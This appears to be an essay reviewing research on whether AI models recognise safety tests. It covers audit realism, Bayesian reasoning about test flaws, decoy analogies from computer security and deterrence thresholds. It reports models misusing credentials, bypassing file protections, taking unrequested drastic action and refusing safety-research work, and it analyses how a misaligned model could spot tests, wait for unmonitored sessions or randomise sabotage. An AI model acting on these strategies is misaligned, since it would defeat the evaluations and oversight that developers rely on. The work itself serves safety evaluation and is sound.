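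Newer judges have been much harder to fool, even on ordinary tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues built staged sessions from the first user messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had judges compare each one with its original. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge mistook the staged session for the real one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, no single technique raised it to 20%, whereas a judge with 62% accuracy would give a win rate of 38%. The set-ups differed in other ways, but flaws in the staging are clearly still a problem, alongside models recognizing tests from the task itself.

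One technique was to run the model under test inside a real coding tool (Claude Code or a rival product) instead of an imitation. The researchers intercepted the traffic so that the auditor could still play the user and supply the results of tool calls, while the system prompts, tool definitions and automatic reminders were genuine. On 24 coding scenarios, mostly with high stakes, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The models mentioned being tested about as often as before.

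### How realism changes the temptation

A tester can reduce task-driven awareness by choosing a temptation that is more common in ordinary work, but this changes what the test measures. This happened when Ahlqvist and colleagues had an auditor revise its scenes for realism. The scenes became longer and more gradual, and the invitation to misbehave became less obvious. Sonnet 4.6's score for concerning behaviour rose, while GPT-5.5's fell.

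In the original scenes, Sonnet 4.6 usually faced an openly harmful request and refused it. In the revised ones, the harm either built up slowly or was part of routine work for a plausible employer, and the model more often went along, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that there was a problem. In the original scenes, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when it had found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and couldn't reach a human. The revised scenes never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead.

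GPT-5.5's lower score therefore doesn't show that it would behave better if the extreme situation arose in real use. Sonnet 4.6's higher score also doesn't show that realism alone made it behave worse, because the revised scenes involved subtler kinds of harm too. To isolate the effect of realism, a tester must make the scene more convincing without changing the temptation. The win rate can rise under that condition, as it did in the scenarios where the auditor had kept close to its original instructions.

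### Adding a temptation to a real session

A tester can also keep a real session and invent only its ending. *LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) replays an AI agent's earlier work and appends a prompt that contains the test. Ivanov and Africa have built tests of scheming, sycophancy and sabotage of safety research this way. According to the abstract, these tests are much harder to distinguish from real use than common benchmarks or fully synthetic scenes, and can approach the realism of real conversations. In a forum comment, Ivanov goes further and calls them indistinguishable from production data. Their measure combines models' remarks about tests with a judge's estimate of the probability that a session is a test, so the claim doesn't translate into a win rate. The appended prompt also has to supply all the temptation to misbehave, and a request that few users would send is still suspicious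 after a real conversation.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gives the auditor more freedom. The auditor reads the real beginning of a session and continues it for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the tool results. The sessions come from SWE-Chat, a public collection of coding work, so outside testers can use the method too. Lim and Neo steered 100 of these sessions towards each of three mild temptations and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

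| Situation | Overstepping | Runs in which it happened, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's login fails, and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file | Using the colleague's account | 1 to 6 in 100 |
| The file that the model needs to edit is read-only | Getting round the protection | 87 to 94 in 100 |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files anyway | 6 to 31 in 100 |

A judge compared some of these continuations with 30 other real sessions. The continuations had a win rate of 42%, against 43% for the real sessions they grew from and 29% for scenes that the auditor invented from scratch around the same temptations. The 43% is a better baseline than 50% because it is this judge's result for sessions known to be real. The comparison covered only ten of the 100 sessions, but the 95% interval for the difference was narrow, from 4 points below the real sessions to 1.5 points above.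 A scan for voiced suspicion found that the models wondered about a test in 5 of 900 continuations and never asserted that they were in one. The same scan flagged 1 of the 100 real sessions.

These results are encouraging, but the comparison was fairly easy to pass. Every continuation included its real beginning, which could have made a less convincing ending harder to notice. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had also played the auditor, and it seems lenient. It gave invented scenes 29%, while the judges used by Ahlqvist and colleagues gave their invented scenes between 1% and 14%, though those scenes often involved stronger temptations. A stronger judge that saw only the endings would be a better check.

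The realism also had a drawback. Lim and Neo told the auditor to observe rather than push, so some models never came across the colleague's login details. The low rate in that situation therefore partly reflects tests in which the model had no chance to use those details.

The read-only file raises a different problem, since a model may reasonably think the permission is broken. Lim and Neo repeated those runs with a project rule that forbade editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped bypassing the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 runs. This fits Moonshot's own warning that the model can be excessively proactive. A mild temptation can evidently reveal differences between models, but a strategic misaligned model would have little reason to risk exposure over a locked file.

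Järviniemi and colleagues drew on a real attack, the July 2026 incident, to create a more serious temptation. They still left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The simulated tools are one likely reason it did. But the original session was also a hacking exercise, and such exercises often contain simulated parts, so a model would have had some reason for suspicion even in the real session.

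## How the messiness of real use hides flaws in tests

Real work other than hacking exercises can also look staged. Users give models broken tools, out-of-date files, toy examples and strange requests, and some users are running tests of their own. Evaluators can therefore argue that a flaw in a scenario doesn't necessarily mean it is a test. If a flaw is common in real use, a misaligned model that behaved well whenever it noticed that flaw would also behave well in much of its real work. By Bayes' rule, the strength of this argument depends on how often each kind of flaw occurs in tests and in real use.

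### The mess in chat, coding and company work

Much of the mess in chat comes from what users send, including the schoolwork and informal trials of the model that misled OpenAI's classifier. A homework question pasted into ChatGPT can match an exam benchmark question word for word. Some users try to trick the model into breaking its rules, as safety testers do.

A real chat can also look wrong to a model when it mentions events from after the model's training data end. A true statement about last week's news, for example, may look like a tester's mistake. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to prove to Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, the model replied that he was fabricating evidence and that his screenshots contained "dead giveaways".

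*AIs will be used in unhinged configurations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, responds to the complaint that safety tests are too artificial by listing real set-ups that are just as bizarre. Some programmers run a "Ralph Wiggum loop", a short script that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt until the task is done, often overnight with nobody watching. Google's command-line coding tool gives the model an instruction in capital letters not to use too many tokens. Some Gemini models get stuck announcing what they are about to do, and in some configurations this happens in 3% to 5% of simultaneous requests.

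Other requests look odd because no person wrote them. Li and colleagues dropped one of the questions from the 2025 study because it assumed that real requests always come from humans, so it would have mislabelled requests from, for example, a company's automatic email sorter. A commenter on *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* wrote that developers often use software to optimise their prompts, and that the results tend to be weird.

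In company work, an ordinary feature can look like bait. While working inside Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 set a variable whose name included DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED so that it could use an internal tool in an unsupported way. A tester designing a honeypot might well have rejected that name as too obvious.

These examples show that real use is messy, but they don't show how messy, because the post gives a frequency only for the looping bug. Its author is also more worried about accidents than about misaligned models that recognise tests.

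### Flawed sessions and clean sessions

A flaw such as instructions that mention a nonexistent file might appear in 95% of tests and 40% of real sessions. A model that initially considers a test and real use equally likely, then finds this flaw, should put the probability that it is being tested at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. If it behaved well only when it saw the flaw, it would do so in 95% of tests, but also in 40% of its real work.

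If the model finds no such flaw, the probability that the session is real is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. Messy real sessions make flawed tests harder to recognize, but they don't hide the clean real sessions, which make up 60% of real use in this example. A misaligned model that waits until it is confident that a session is real can ignore the messy sessions and look for clean ones. Even if 80% of real sessions had the flaw, a session without it would still be 80% likely to be real.

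Testers can do more by making the flaw rarer in tests, but they shouldn't eliminate it. If no test mentioned a missing file, any mention of one would prove that the session was real. To reveal nothing, the flaw must be equally common in tests and real use, which here means it must appear in 40% of tests.

The judge that Kissane and colleagues used often flagged staged projects as "too clean". The absence of one kind of mess is only weak evidence that a session is a test, but several absences together can be strong evidence. If ten independent kinds of mess each appear in 40% of real sessions and 5% of tests, a test is about 99 times as likely as a real session to have none of them, since (0.95 / 0.60)^10 ≈ 99. So the messiness of real use can also make a test easier to recognize if the test has too little of it.

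### Ordinary requests and dramatic opportunities

A model's starting estimate that it is being tested should be the share of tests among sessions of the same kind, so few models would start at even odds. This share varies widely. Nearly everybody who asks a model to reword an email wants the email reworded, but most people who offer a model control of a nuclear arsenal are probably testing it or playing a game. The table shows the effect of the flaw from the example above at three such shares.

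| Share of tests among sessions of this kind | Probability of a test if the flaw is present | Probability of a test if the flaw is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (an ordinary request) | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 70% | 8% |
| 95% (a dramatic opportunity) | 98% | 61% |

The claim that one inconsistency is enough to reveal a test is badly wrong for ordinary requests. Almost all of these requests come from real users, so even a session with an inconsistency is almost certainly real. The same base rate makes it easy for a model to recognize when it is deployed. It can be 99.9% sure that a request to reword an email is real if it contains no inconsistencies, though it can do little harm there.

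The messiness of real use makes a classifier's "test" verdicts unreliable, but not its "real use" verdicts. OpenAI's classifier recognised about 99% of traditional tests and wrongly flagged 5.38% of real conversations as tests. If 1 conversation in 100 were a traditional test, only about 16% of the flagged conversations would be tests, but about 99.99% of those classified as real would be real.

Most dramatic opportunities to misbehave are tests. Even if a model checks one for a flaw and finds none, it is still more likely to be a test than real, so a cautious misaligned model should let it pass. This protection can disappear quickly if the model can check for several kinds of flaw. Suppose that three independent kinds each appear in 95% of tests and 40% of real sessions. The absence of each one divides the odds of a test by 12, so an opportunity with none of them goes from 95% likely to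 be a test to about 99% likely to be real. About one real opportunity in five would have none of these flaws, compared with one test in 8,000. The model would miss most of its real chances, but it would hardly ever misbehave in a test.

Not every kind of dramatic opportunity is mostly staged, either. Fake offers of a nuclear arsenal are easy to produce and can greatly outnumber real ones. But if the argument about the cost of testing is right, most opportunities that come with years of consistent company records could be real. A strategic model would use the base rate of staged opportunities in the narrowest category it could identify, rather than in dramatic situations generally.

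### Real sessions that look staged

Kissane and colleagues tested whether strange real sessions look like tests. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real transcripts and rank them by realism. The 30 transcripts came from three groups: ten coding sessions, ten chats with users in unusual or vulnerable situations and ten chats with harmful requests. The model generally ranked the groups in that order, from most to least realistic.

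The two groups of chats came from the same public collection, WildChat, so the difference between them probably reflects what the users asked for. The contrast with the coding sessions is harder to interpret because those also differ in format and age. The judge had to rank one transcript below the other even if both looked real, so the result shows which real sessions look more staged, but not how many the judge would mistake for tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so a harmful request may help a test go undetected by one model but not by another.

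The researchers also checked whether harmful requests make models suspect a test when nobody asks them about it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations and searched the new responses for remarks about tests. Both models are known for making such remarks, but they made them in only about 1% of cases. Sonnet 4.5 made them in 36.3% of cases in the UK institute's staged sabotage scenarios. The tasks and the scans differed, so the two rates can't be compared precisely, but harmful real chats evidently prompt far fewer such remarks than those scenarios did.

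Qwen3.5-27B voices suspicion more often. Donnelly and colleagues measured rates of 9.5% on WildChat, 14.0% on HarmBench and 0.5% on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful jobs. For this model, voiced suspicion is a poor way to tell real users from benchmarks, because it is only about 1.5 times as likely on HarmBench as on WildChat and 19 times less likely on AgentHarm.

Some of that suspicion may be justified. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a conversation with a real user can still be a test, since real users try jailbreaks too. Their version of Qwen, trained to add the sign § when it believes it is being evaluated, did so in 14.8% of WildChat conversations. Telling it that it was deployed lowered this to 7.6%, while telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered it to 0.2%. The researchers suggest that the first statement had less effect because a deployed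 model can still be evaluated. A misaligned model has reason to take a user's test seriously, because a user who catches it misbehaving can publish the transcript.

### Suspicion that arises equally in both

Souly and colleagues at the UK institute argue that task-driven awareness does no harm if a model faces the same mix of tasks in tests and in real use, because the suspicion then affects its behaviour the same way in both. In a forum comment, Ivanov similarly calls suspicion in real use an "acceptable byproduct" as long as models can't tell tests and real use apart.

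If s is the share of sessions in which the model is suspicious, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

A model might misbehave in 0.1% of sessions when it suspects it is being tested and in 2% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 60% of tests, it misbehaves in 0.86% of them. If it is also suspicious in 60% of comparable real sessions, it misbehaves at the same rate there, and the test result is accurate. If it is suspicious in only 5% of real sessions, it misbehaves in about 1.9% of them, more than twice the rate in tests.

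There is some evidence that models are about as suspicious of real sessions as of staged ones in ordinary coding. When Souly and colleagues asked models after each session whether it had been an evaluation, the models said yes about as often for real sessions as for staged versions of the same tasks. Some test behaviour also recurred in the institute's real work. Sonnet 4.5, which often refused to help with safety research in the staged scenarios, later refused to help a researcher format descriptions of those scenarios. It also refused to help edit transcripts so that models under evaluation would report being deployed, and agreed only after the researcher wrote a justification. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused the editing request even with the justification. Two incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the refusals weren't just a reaction to staging.

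The condition that tasks must be the same is hardest to meet for high-stakes tasks, where it matters most. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. There may therefore be no real sessions that could raise the same suspicion. If companies later make such tasks routine, models may come to find them normal, and earlier test results would then reflect a level of suspicion that no longer exists.

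A model can be equally suspicious on average in tests and in real use, yet behave differently in the two. For example, it could suspect a test in 20% of tests and 20% of real sessions, but opportunities for sabotage could trigger the suspicion in tests while homework questions trigger it in real use. The model would then behave well when a tester gave it a chance to sabotage something, but might not when it had a real chance. Evaluators therefore have to compare suspicion within each kind of task. Even if the rates match perfectly, which makes the tests representative, the model may still be unsafe, since a model that becomes reckless whenever it suspects a simulation would be reckless in both settings.

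### Where real mess gives no cover

The messiness of real use hides a test's flaws only if it resembles them. Real tools break, but they usually fail in the same way each time, whereas a tool simulated by another model may show a file and later show it with different contents. Such contradictions are rare in real use, even though real services often fail. *If this were a test, how much would it cost* gives subtler examples, such as how quickly online services respond and how modification dates are distributed across files. An unnatural pattern of dates is just as suspicious when the user makes typos or forgets attachments.

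The essay also mentions a sign of testing that careless users and their messy files couldn't explain. A model with internet access could search for text in its own style. A widely used model would find plenty, so if the model finds none, its developer probably hasn't released it yet.

So far, the strangeness of some real chats has done little to hide the flaws in staged audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their audits with the same 20 WildChat conversations that Kissane and colleagues had used, half with harmful requests and half with unusual or vulnerable users. Before the researchers improved the audits, they were judged more realistic than the real chats in only 1% to 14% of comparisons, depending on the judge. That share should have been much higher if strangeness alone made a session look staged. The comparison may slightly understate how much messy real use hides flaws, because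 a long audit with tools may be easy to tell from a chat by its format alone. It still shows that a judge can tell strange real sessions from strange staged ones.

Nobody has measured how messy high-stakes work is. The variable at Anthropic suggests that important workplaces aren't tidy, and a larger body of records can contain more mistakes. However, Ivanov suspects that real environments where a model could do a lot of harm always come with a lot of context, which gives the model more to check. People also take more care over the information that an important task depends on. A company's old meeting notes may be a mess while the configuration of its main computing cluster is in good order, because the cluster wouldn't run otherwise. The messy notes would have little effect on a model that used the configuration to judge whether the scene was real.

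The messiness of real use also has to hide flaws from a model that combines many weak signs. Suppose there are 100 independent signs, each present in 60% of tests and 40% of real sessions. Each sign is only 1.5 times as likely to appear in a test, so it is weak evidence alone. But a typical test has 60 signs present and 40 absent, which gives a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5^20, or about 3,300. A model that classified any session with more than 50 signs as a test would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

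Real signs are not independent, because one careless user can produce many kinds of mess at once. This helps the evaluator. If the 100 signs came in ten groups, with the signs in each group always appearing together, a typical test would contain six groups, and the ratio would be only 1.5^2, or 2.25.

Li and colleagues have some evidence of how much current models gain from combining signs. In a trial with four models, judges classified transcripts better when the researchers combined each judge's answers to several questions, but the improvement levelled off at about five to seven questions. However, many of the questions were near-paraphrases, and the same judge answered them all from the same text, so its answers probably repeated the same few impressions. A model trained on many labelled sessions to look for separate clues might find much more in the same transcripts.

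## Making real use resemble tests on purpose

Developers could make a model's real work look more like a test, instead of making tests more realistic. This would let them choose which differences between tests and real use to hide, whereas the natural messiness of real use hides only the test flaws that happen to resemble it. *If this were a test, how much would it cost* discusses several such proposals, all of which make the model less useful. Some add flaws to the information the model receives in real use, and others withhold or degrade that information.

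### Why tests and real use need the same restrictions

If testers can't fake the internet convincingly, they can turn off the model's access to it. The model then has less to check, so it finds fewer signs of a test. But if the model has internet access in real use, a working connection becomes a sign that it isn't being tested.

Suppose 99% of opportunities of some dramatic kind are tests, and the internet works in 1 in 1,000 of those tests but in 80% of real cases. A model that finds a working connection can be 89% sure that its opportunity is real, up from 1%. If no test has a connection, a model that can tell a real connection from a simulated one can be certain when it finds one. Although the restriction has made tests harder to recognise, it has made real use easier to recognise, which is what a model waiting for a safe opportunity needs.

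Developers can avoid this by restricting real work in the same way. The bluntest restriction is to give the model no internet access anywhere, which Kovařík and Gavenčiak consider unrealistic for most valuable uses of AI. The table shows milder changes.

| Change to real use | What the model would observe | What the work loses |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless flaws, such as an occasional out-of-date file | The same kinds of error at work as in tests | A little time and accuracy, or much more if a flaw turns out to matter |
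| Refuse some requests for information, and remove dates and names | Gaps in the same places in both settings | Any task that depends on a missing item |
| Lower the quality of data to what a test can fake | Equally blurred camera pictures, for example | Precision, and whatever the model could have done with better data |
| Give only what the task needs | A small, edited set of facts, and minimal answers to requests for more | Context that nobody knew would help, and the time of whoever approves requests |

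A filter has to refuse requests based on what the model asks for. If it blocks 20% of requests at random and five websites carry the same paper, the model has a 99.97% chance of getting the paper from at least one of them. To withhold the paper, a developer would have to block all five. Developers would also have to block any site that could reveal whether a scene is a test, even when the site would be useful for real work.

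Giving the model only the information it needs leaves the tester with less to invent, but those facts must still agree with one another. Kovařík and Gavenčiak also expect people to follow this policy poorly. Under time pressure, staff would give the model whatever it asked for, and the model could learn that generous answers are a sign of real use.

### What deliberate flaws can and can't hide

Kovařík and Gavenčiak think some of these restrictions are worth trying, but they reject deliberate flaws, which they think very likely wouldn't work. They also think the flaws would be harmful, because developers might feel safe and neglect better methods.

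One objection is that a developer can copy into real use only the test flaws that somebody has thought of. If tests sometimes contain out-of-date files, the developer can add such files to real work at the same rate, so that they no longer help the model tell the two apart. But the model may still detect a difference that nobody thought to copy.

The benefit of making real use resemble tests depends on which differences remain. Suppose a real session differs from a test in ten independent ways, each of which favours real use by 3 to 1. Together they favour real use by about 59,000 to 1. If the developer removes nine of them, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and a model that started at even odds would be only 75% sure that the session was real. Removing most of the differences can therefore help a lot when each is a weak sign, but it achieves almost nothing if the one that remains favours real use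 by 1,000 to 1. The developer may not know which case applies.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a developer can't corrupt information that the task depends on. Glitches in a self-driving car's sensors might make it crash, and false figures in a tax return cause trouble with the tax office. Once a model understands that developers plant errors only in unimportant information, it can ignore that information and check the rest. In complex work, the developer may not know which information is important.

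Both objections are strongest for demanding work, where the model needs a lot of accurate information. They are much weaker for tasks like translating a letter, sorting emails or reviewing a self-contained piece of code. A developer could remove names, dates and internet access from these tasks with little loss. Most of them also give a model little chance to do serious harm, which fits the conjecture that high-stakes work is hard to fake. An AI that checks another AI's actions for sabotage may be an exception, because it could do great harm by staying silent but may need only a transcript to do its work.

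Kovařík and Gavenčiak complain that supporters of deliberate flaws offer clever arguments instead of attacking their own set-up to see whether the flaws work. Their own case against flaws is also an argument without an experiment. Some evidence comes from computer security, where defenders have tried making real systems look like traps.

### Decoy computers and fake decoys

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy system that defenders set up to attract intruders and study their methods. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any visitor is probably hostile. *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025) describes a long-standing conflict between making decoys realistic and keeping them safe. Simple decoys with scripted replies are safe but easy to spot, while convincing ones have traditionally needed real system resources, which an intruder could misuse.

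*Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Duong and Custy, 2006) proposed planting the signs of a decoy on ordinary machines to put intruders off. According to the paper, intruders recognise decoys mainly by finding traces of known decoy software or by noticing that a machine without real users doesn't resemble an ordinary computer.

They expected this to work because an intruder can usually go elsewhere. Suppose scouting a machine takes 1 minute, breaking in takes 30, and a decoy is worth a fifth as much to the intruder as an ordinary machine. If the intruder thinks a machine is equally likely to be either, its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60% of an ordinary machine's. Starting again elsewhere takes 31 minutes and yields full value, so the intruder should leave if the remaining work would take more than about 18.6 minutes (60% of 31). The risk that a decoy will record the intruder's methods lowers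 this limit slightly.

The disguise works best when it is rare. In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) calculated that if 10% of machines are fake decoys, meaning real machines made to look like decoys, it is worthwhile for an intruder to check whether an apparent decoy is fake only if the check takes less than about 26 seconds. If half of all machines are fake decoys, checking is generally worthwhile. A developer who made all of a model's real work look like a test would far exceed that share. But the researchers also noted that intruders who learn to ignore the signs of a decoy are easier to catch with a genuine one. Evaluators might welcome this, since a misaligned model that ignored signs of a test would expose itself in tests.

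Rowe and colleagues' own experiments provide only weak evidence that intruders avoid machines that look like decoys. They connected genuine decoys to the internet for 42 days and gradually made them more obvious. Security alerts fell by 37% from the first half of the period to the second, but rose by about a third when grouped by the address they came from. Attacks also fell over a longer 46-week run, partly, it seems, because new machines attract more attacks. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

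The evidence from malicious software is stronger. Some malware stays inactive when it detects an isolated computer of the kind analysts use to study it. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) found evasion techniques in more than 40% of the samples collected in 2020. *SCARECROW* describes a program that makes ordinary users' computers look like analysts' computers. The program deactivated 89.56% of the evasive samples in its evaluation, with little or no effect on the most commonly used legitimate software.

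Frederick, Rowe and Wong present the defender as having to choose between disguising a decoy as a real machine and disguising a real machine as a decoy. SCARECROW suggests a third option, which is to give both the same disguise. When it ran on both users' and analysts' computers, the best existing detection methods couldn't tell the two kinds of computer apart. An AI developer could similarly use the same software to add flaws or block requests in both tests and real use.

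### Warnings, decoys and human intruders

Rowe and colleagues suggested that defenders could get some of the benefit just by spreading rumours of fake decoys. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) tested a related idea by analysing the work of 123 professionals who spent a day trying to break into a simulated network. Some participants faced networks with decoys and others didn't, and some in each group received a warning that there might be deception.

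Participants without decoys triggered an average of 3.87 alerts for one well-known attack on real machines if they had no warning, and 3.82 if they had one. With decoys, the averages were 2.90 without a warning and 0.87 with one. Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist. The researchers suspect the simulated network was too tidy to make the warning believable. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

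This suggests that a developer can't rely on just telling the model that real work may be a test. The model may also need to encounter convincing tests, and real work with features it could mistake for signs of a test.

### AI intruders and decoys

AI attackers don't always act on their suspicions. In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave 21 models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file lists and web server logs. The models had to mark what they would attack and what looked like a trap. According to *Hacking the Hackers*, the company's white paper on the study, the models fell for the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. But the models were better at finding real weaknesses (77.6% against 44%).

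When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10%, yet they attacked traps at similar rates, 73% and 68%. Across the models, the correlation between recognising traps and avoiding them was only 0.08.

Nothing was at stake for these models, since each answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, as hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*. The blogger also notes that the results conflict with an earlier study by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. In that study, warning AI attackers about possible decoys sharply reduced their success.

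Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) comes closer to testing fake decoys. AI agents started with limited access to a cloud system and could exploit its weaknesses to reach data or gain more control. The researchers planted a false security report that described the real targets as decoys. Four models, including Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early.

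More capable models may be harder to deter. When Tracebit combined the report with eight other techniques, those four models never reached an objective, but OpenAI's Astra reached one in 8 of 10 runs. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents detect decoys. The researchers had language models imitate 16 web applications and told hacking agents to stop if they wished once they believed a target was a decoy. The agents recognised most of the decoys with scripted replies, but on average only 24% of those run by a language model. Google's Gemini CLI detected more of the model-run decoys, but it also flagged real applications at a similarly high rate.

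The same study shows how making real use resemble a test can slow it down. The language models that ran the decoys typically took 3.3 to 13.7 seconds to reply, and the agents repeatedly cited slow responses as evidence of a decoy. A developer could hide that difference by slowing down real tools, but a delay of 3.3 seconds per call would add more than 16 minutes to a coding task with 300 tool calls. One way of speeding up the decoy also made it easier to detect. With a quicker model, reusing stored replies cut the delay from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds but raised Gemini CLI's detection rate from 50% to 79%.

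### Where the comparison fails

SCARECROW can change what malware detects without disturbing legitimate programs, because those programs rarely check whether they are being analyzed. An AI developer can't do the same, because the model that might misbehave also does the useful work. Any false or missing detail that confuses the model can make that work worse.

Signs of a test can even encourage harm, as when Claude Mythos 5 dismissed real systems as simulated and attacked them. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But if a developer planted signs of a simulation in real security work, a reckless model would find it easier to justify attacking real systems.

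Intruders and misaligned models also have different incentives. Most intruders can choose among many machines of roughly equal value, so they lose little by avoiding one that looks like a decoy. A misaligned model may have only a few chances to do what it wants, which gives it more reason to check each one. It may also lose far more if it mistakes a test for real use, because its developer could retrain or replace it. A capable model could also learn about the new policy and look for other evidence, while existing malware can't revise its checks when defenders change their disguise.

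Rowe and colleagues expected defenders to benefit in the long run, because an attacker "need only make one bad mistake to get detected". This reverses the argument that a single inconsistency defeats the tester. But an intruder usually has to do something forbidden to learn about a machine, while a model can learn about its surroundings just by doing its assigned task.

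## When doubt about being tested deters misbehaviour

Realistic tests can deter a misaligned model by leaving it unsure whether it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour in current models increased when they were made less aware of tests and decreased when they were made more aware. How much doubt it takes to deter a model that weighs consequences depends on what it could gain or lose by misbehaving.

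### How much doubt is enough

Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that it is in a test, G its gain from misbehaving undetected, and L its loss from being caught. Suppose that testers notice all misbehaviour in tests and that nobody notices any in real use. The model's average payoff from misbehaving is then

(1 − p) × G − p × L

If it behaves well, it gets neither the gain nor the loss. A calculating model therefore holds back when this payoff is negative, which happens when

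p > G / (G + L)

This is the same as requiring more than G/L tests for every real opportunity that looks the same to the model.

| Stakes for the model | p must exceed | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Being caught costs nine times the gain (L = 9G) | 10% | More than 1 for every 9 real opportunities |
| Loss and gain are equal (L = G) | 50% | More than 1 for every real opportunity |
| The gain is 100 times the loss (G = 100L) | 99% | More than 100 for every real opportunity |

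Tests that the model recognises don't count towards these numbers, because they give it no reason to doubt that a real opportunity is real.

The threshold changes if the assumptions about detection are wrong. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned model can choose kinds of harm that evaluators would miss or mistake for honest errors. If testers recognise only half of the misbehaviour in their tests, the threshold in the first case rises from 10% to 18%. If monitors catch 5% of misbehaviour in real use, it falls from 10% to about 5%. If they catch more than 10%, the model holds back even without tests.

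### Waiting for the safest session

A high average value of p isn't enough to deter a patient model, because the model can wait for the session in which p is lowest. Suppose a model with L = 9G gets 1,000 opportunities to misbehave. It puts the probability of a test at 50% in 999 of them and at 1% in the other. The average is almost 50%, five times the 10% threshold, but the model can misbehave only in the session where p is 1%, for an expected payoff of 0.9G.

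To change this, the evaluator needs more tests that resemble the exceptional session, not the other 999. At 1%, there is one such test for every 99 real sessions like it, and deterrence would take more than 11 tests for every 99.

Kovařík and colleagues analyse a simple version of this problem, in which a session either gives the model no clue about whether it is a test or settles the question. If the model can often recognise real use, a session without clues is probably a test. The model can then behave well until it sees what they call a "green flag", a clear sign of real use, and running more tests makes no difference. If the model can often recognise tests but hardly ever real use, a session without clues is the best opportunity to misbehave that it can expect. It may therefore misbehave in one, and evaluators will catch it if that session is a test.

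A model that can't tell any sessions apart can't wait for the safest one to misbehave in, but it can still misbehave at random. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* gives the example of a model that does so once in 10,000 interactions. It has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave hundreds of times a day if it had millions of daily interactions. According to the essay, a model might struggle to randomise like this without leaving traces in its reasoning, though it could use events in the outside world as its source of randomness.

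Even a small liking for honest work can make this random strategy unattractive. In the coding-assistant example, a misaligned model that gains nothing from honest work does best by planting a flaw in about 1 task in 1,000. By Kovařík and colleagues' formula, with 1,000 tests, the best rate of planting flaws falls to zero once an honest task is worth at least 1/1,001 as much to the model as a planted flaw. Any higher rate would risk the model's release, and with it the value of all the honest work it would do afterwards.

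Large gains from misbehaving weaken deterrence even when the model can't wait for a safer session. If the loss stays the same and the gain grows from 100 to 1,000 times that loss, the threshold rises from 99% to 99.9%. Evaluators would then need ten times as many convincing tests of these high-gain situations, which are probably the most expensive to fake.

If the model doesn't mind being caught, L is zero and the threshold is 100%. This could be true of a model that doesn't care about its future, one that its developer is about to retire, or one that expects the developer to ignore what the test finds. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* notes that competition may push companies to release even suspicious models. If a developer acts on only one warning in ten, an expected loss of 9G shrinks to 0.9G, and the threshold rises from 10% to 53%.

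### What makes waiting costly

A model with only one opportunity to misbehave can't wait for a safer one. It misbehaves if p is below the threshold in that session, accepting the remaining risk, and never misbehaves if p is above it.

Rivals and successors can put a model with several opportunities in a similar position. Suppose L = G, and the model has an opportunity now that is 30% likely to be a test. Acting on it is worth 0.4G on average. A later opportunity that is only 1% likely to be a test would be worth 0.98G, but only if the model is still in use. If the model thinks there is more than a 59% chance that a newer model will replace it before then, acting now is worth more on average than waiting.

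This impatience makes the model act sooner and take a 30% chance of exposing itself instead of a 1% chance. That doesn't deter the model, but mainly helps evaluators catch it. The impatience helps much less if the model expects its successor to share its goals, because the model could then leave the opportunity to the successor.

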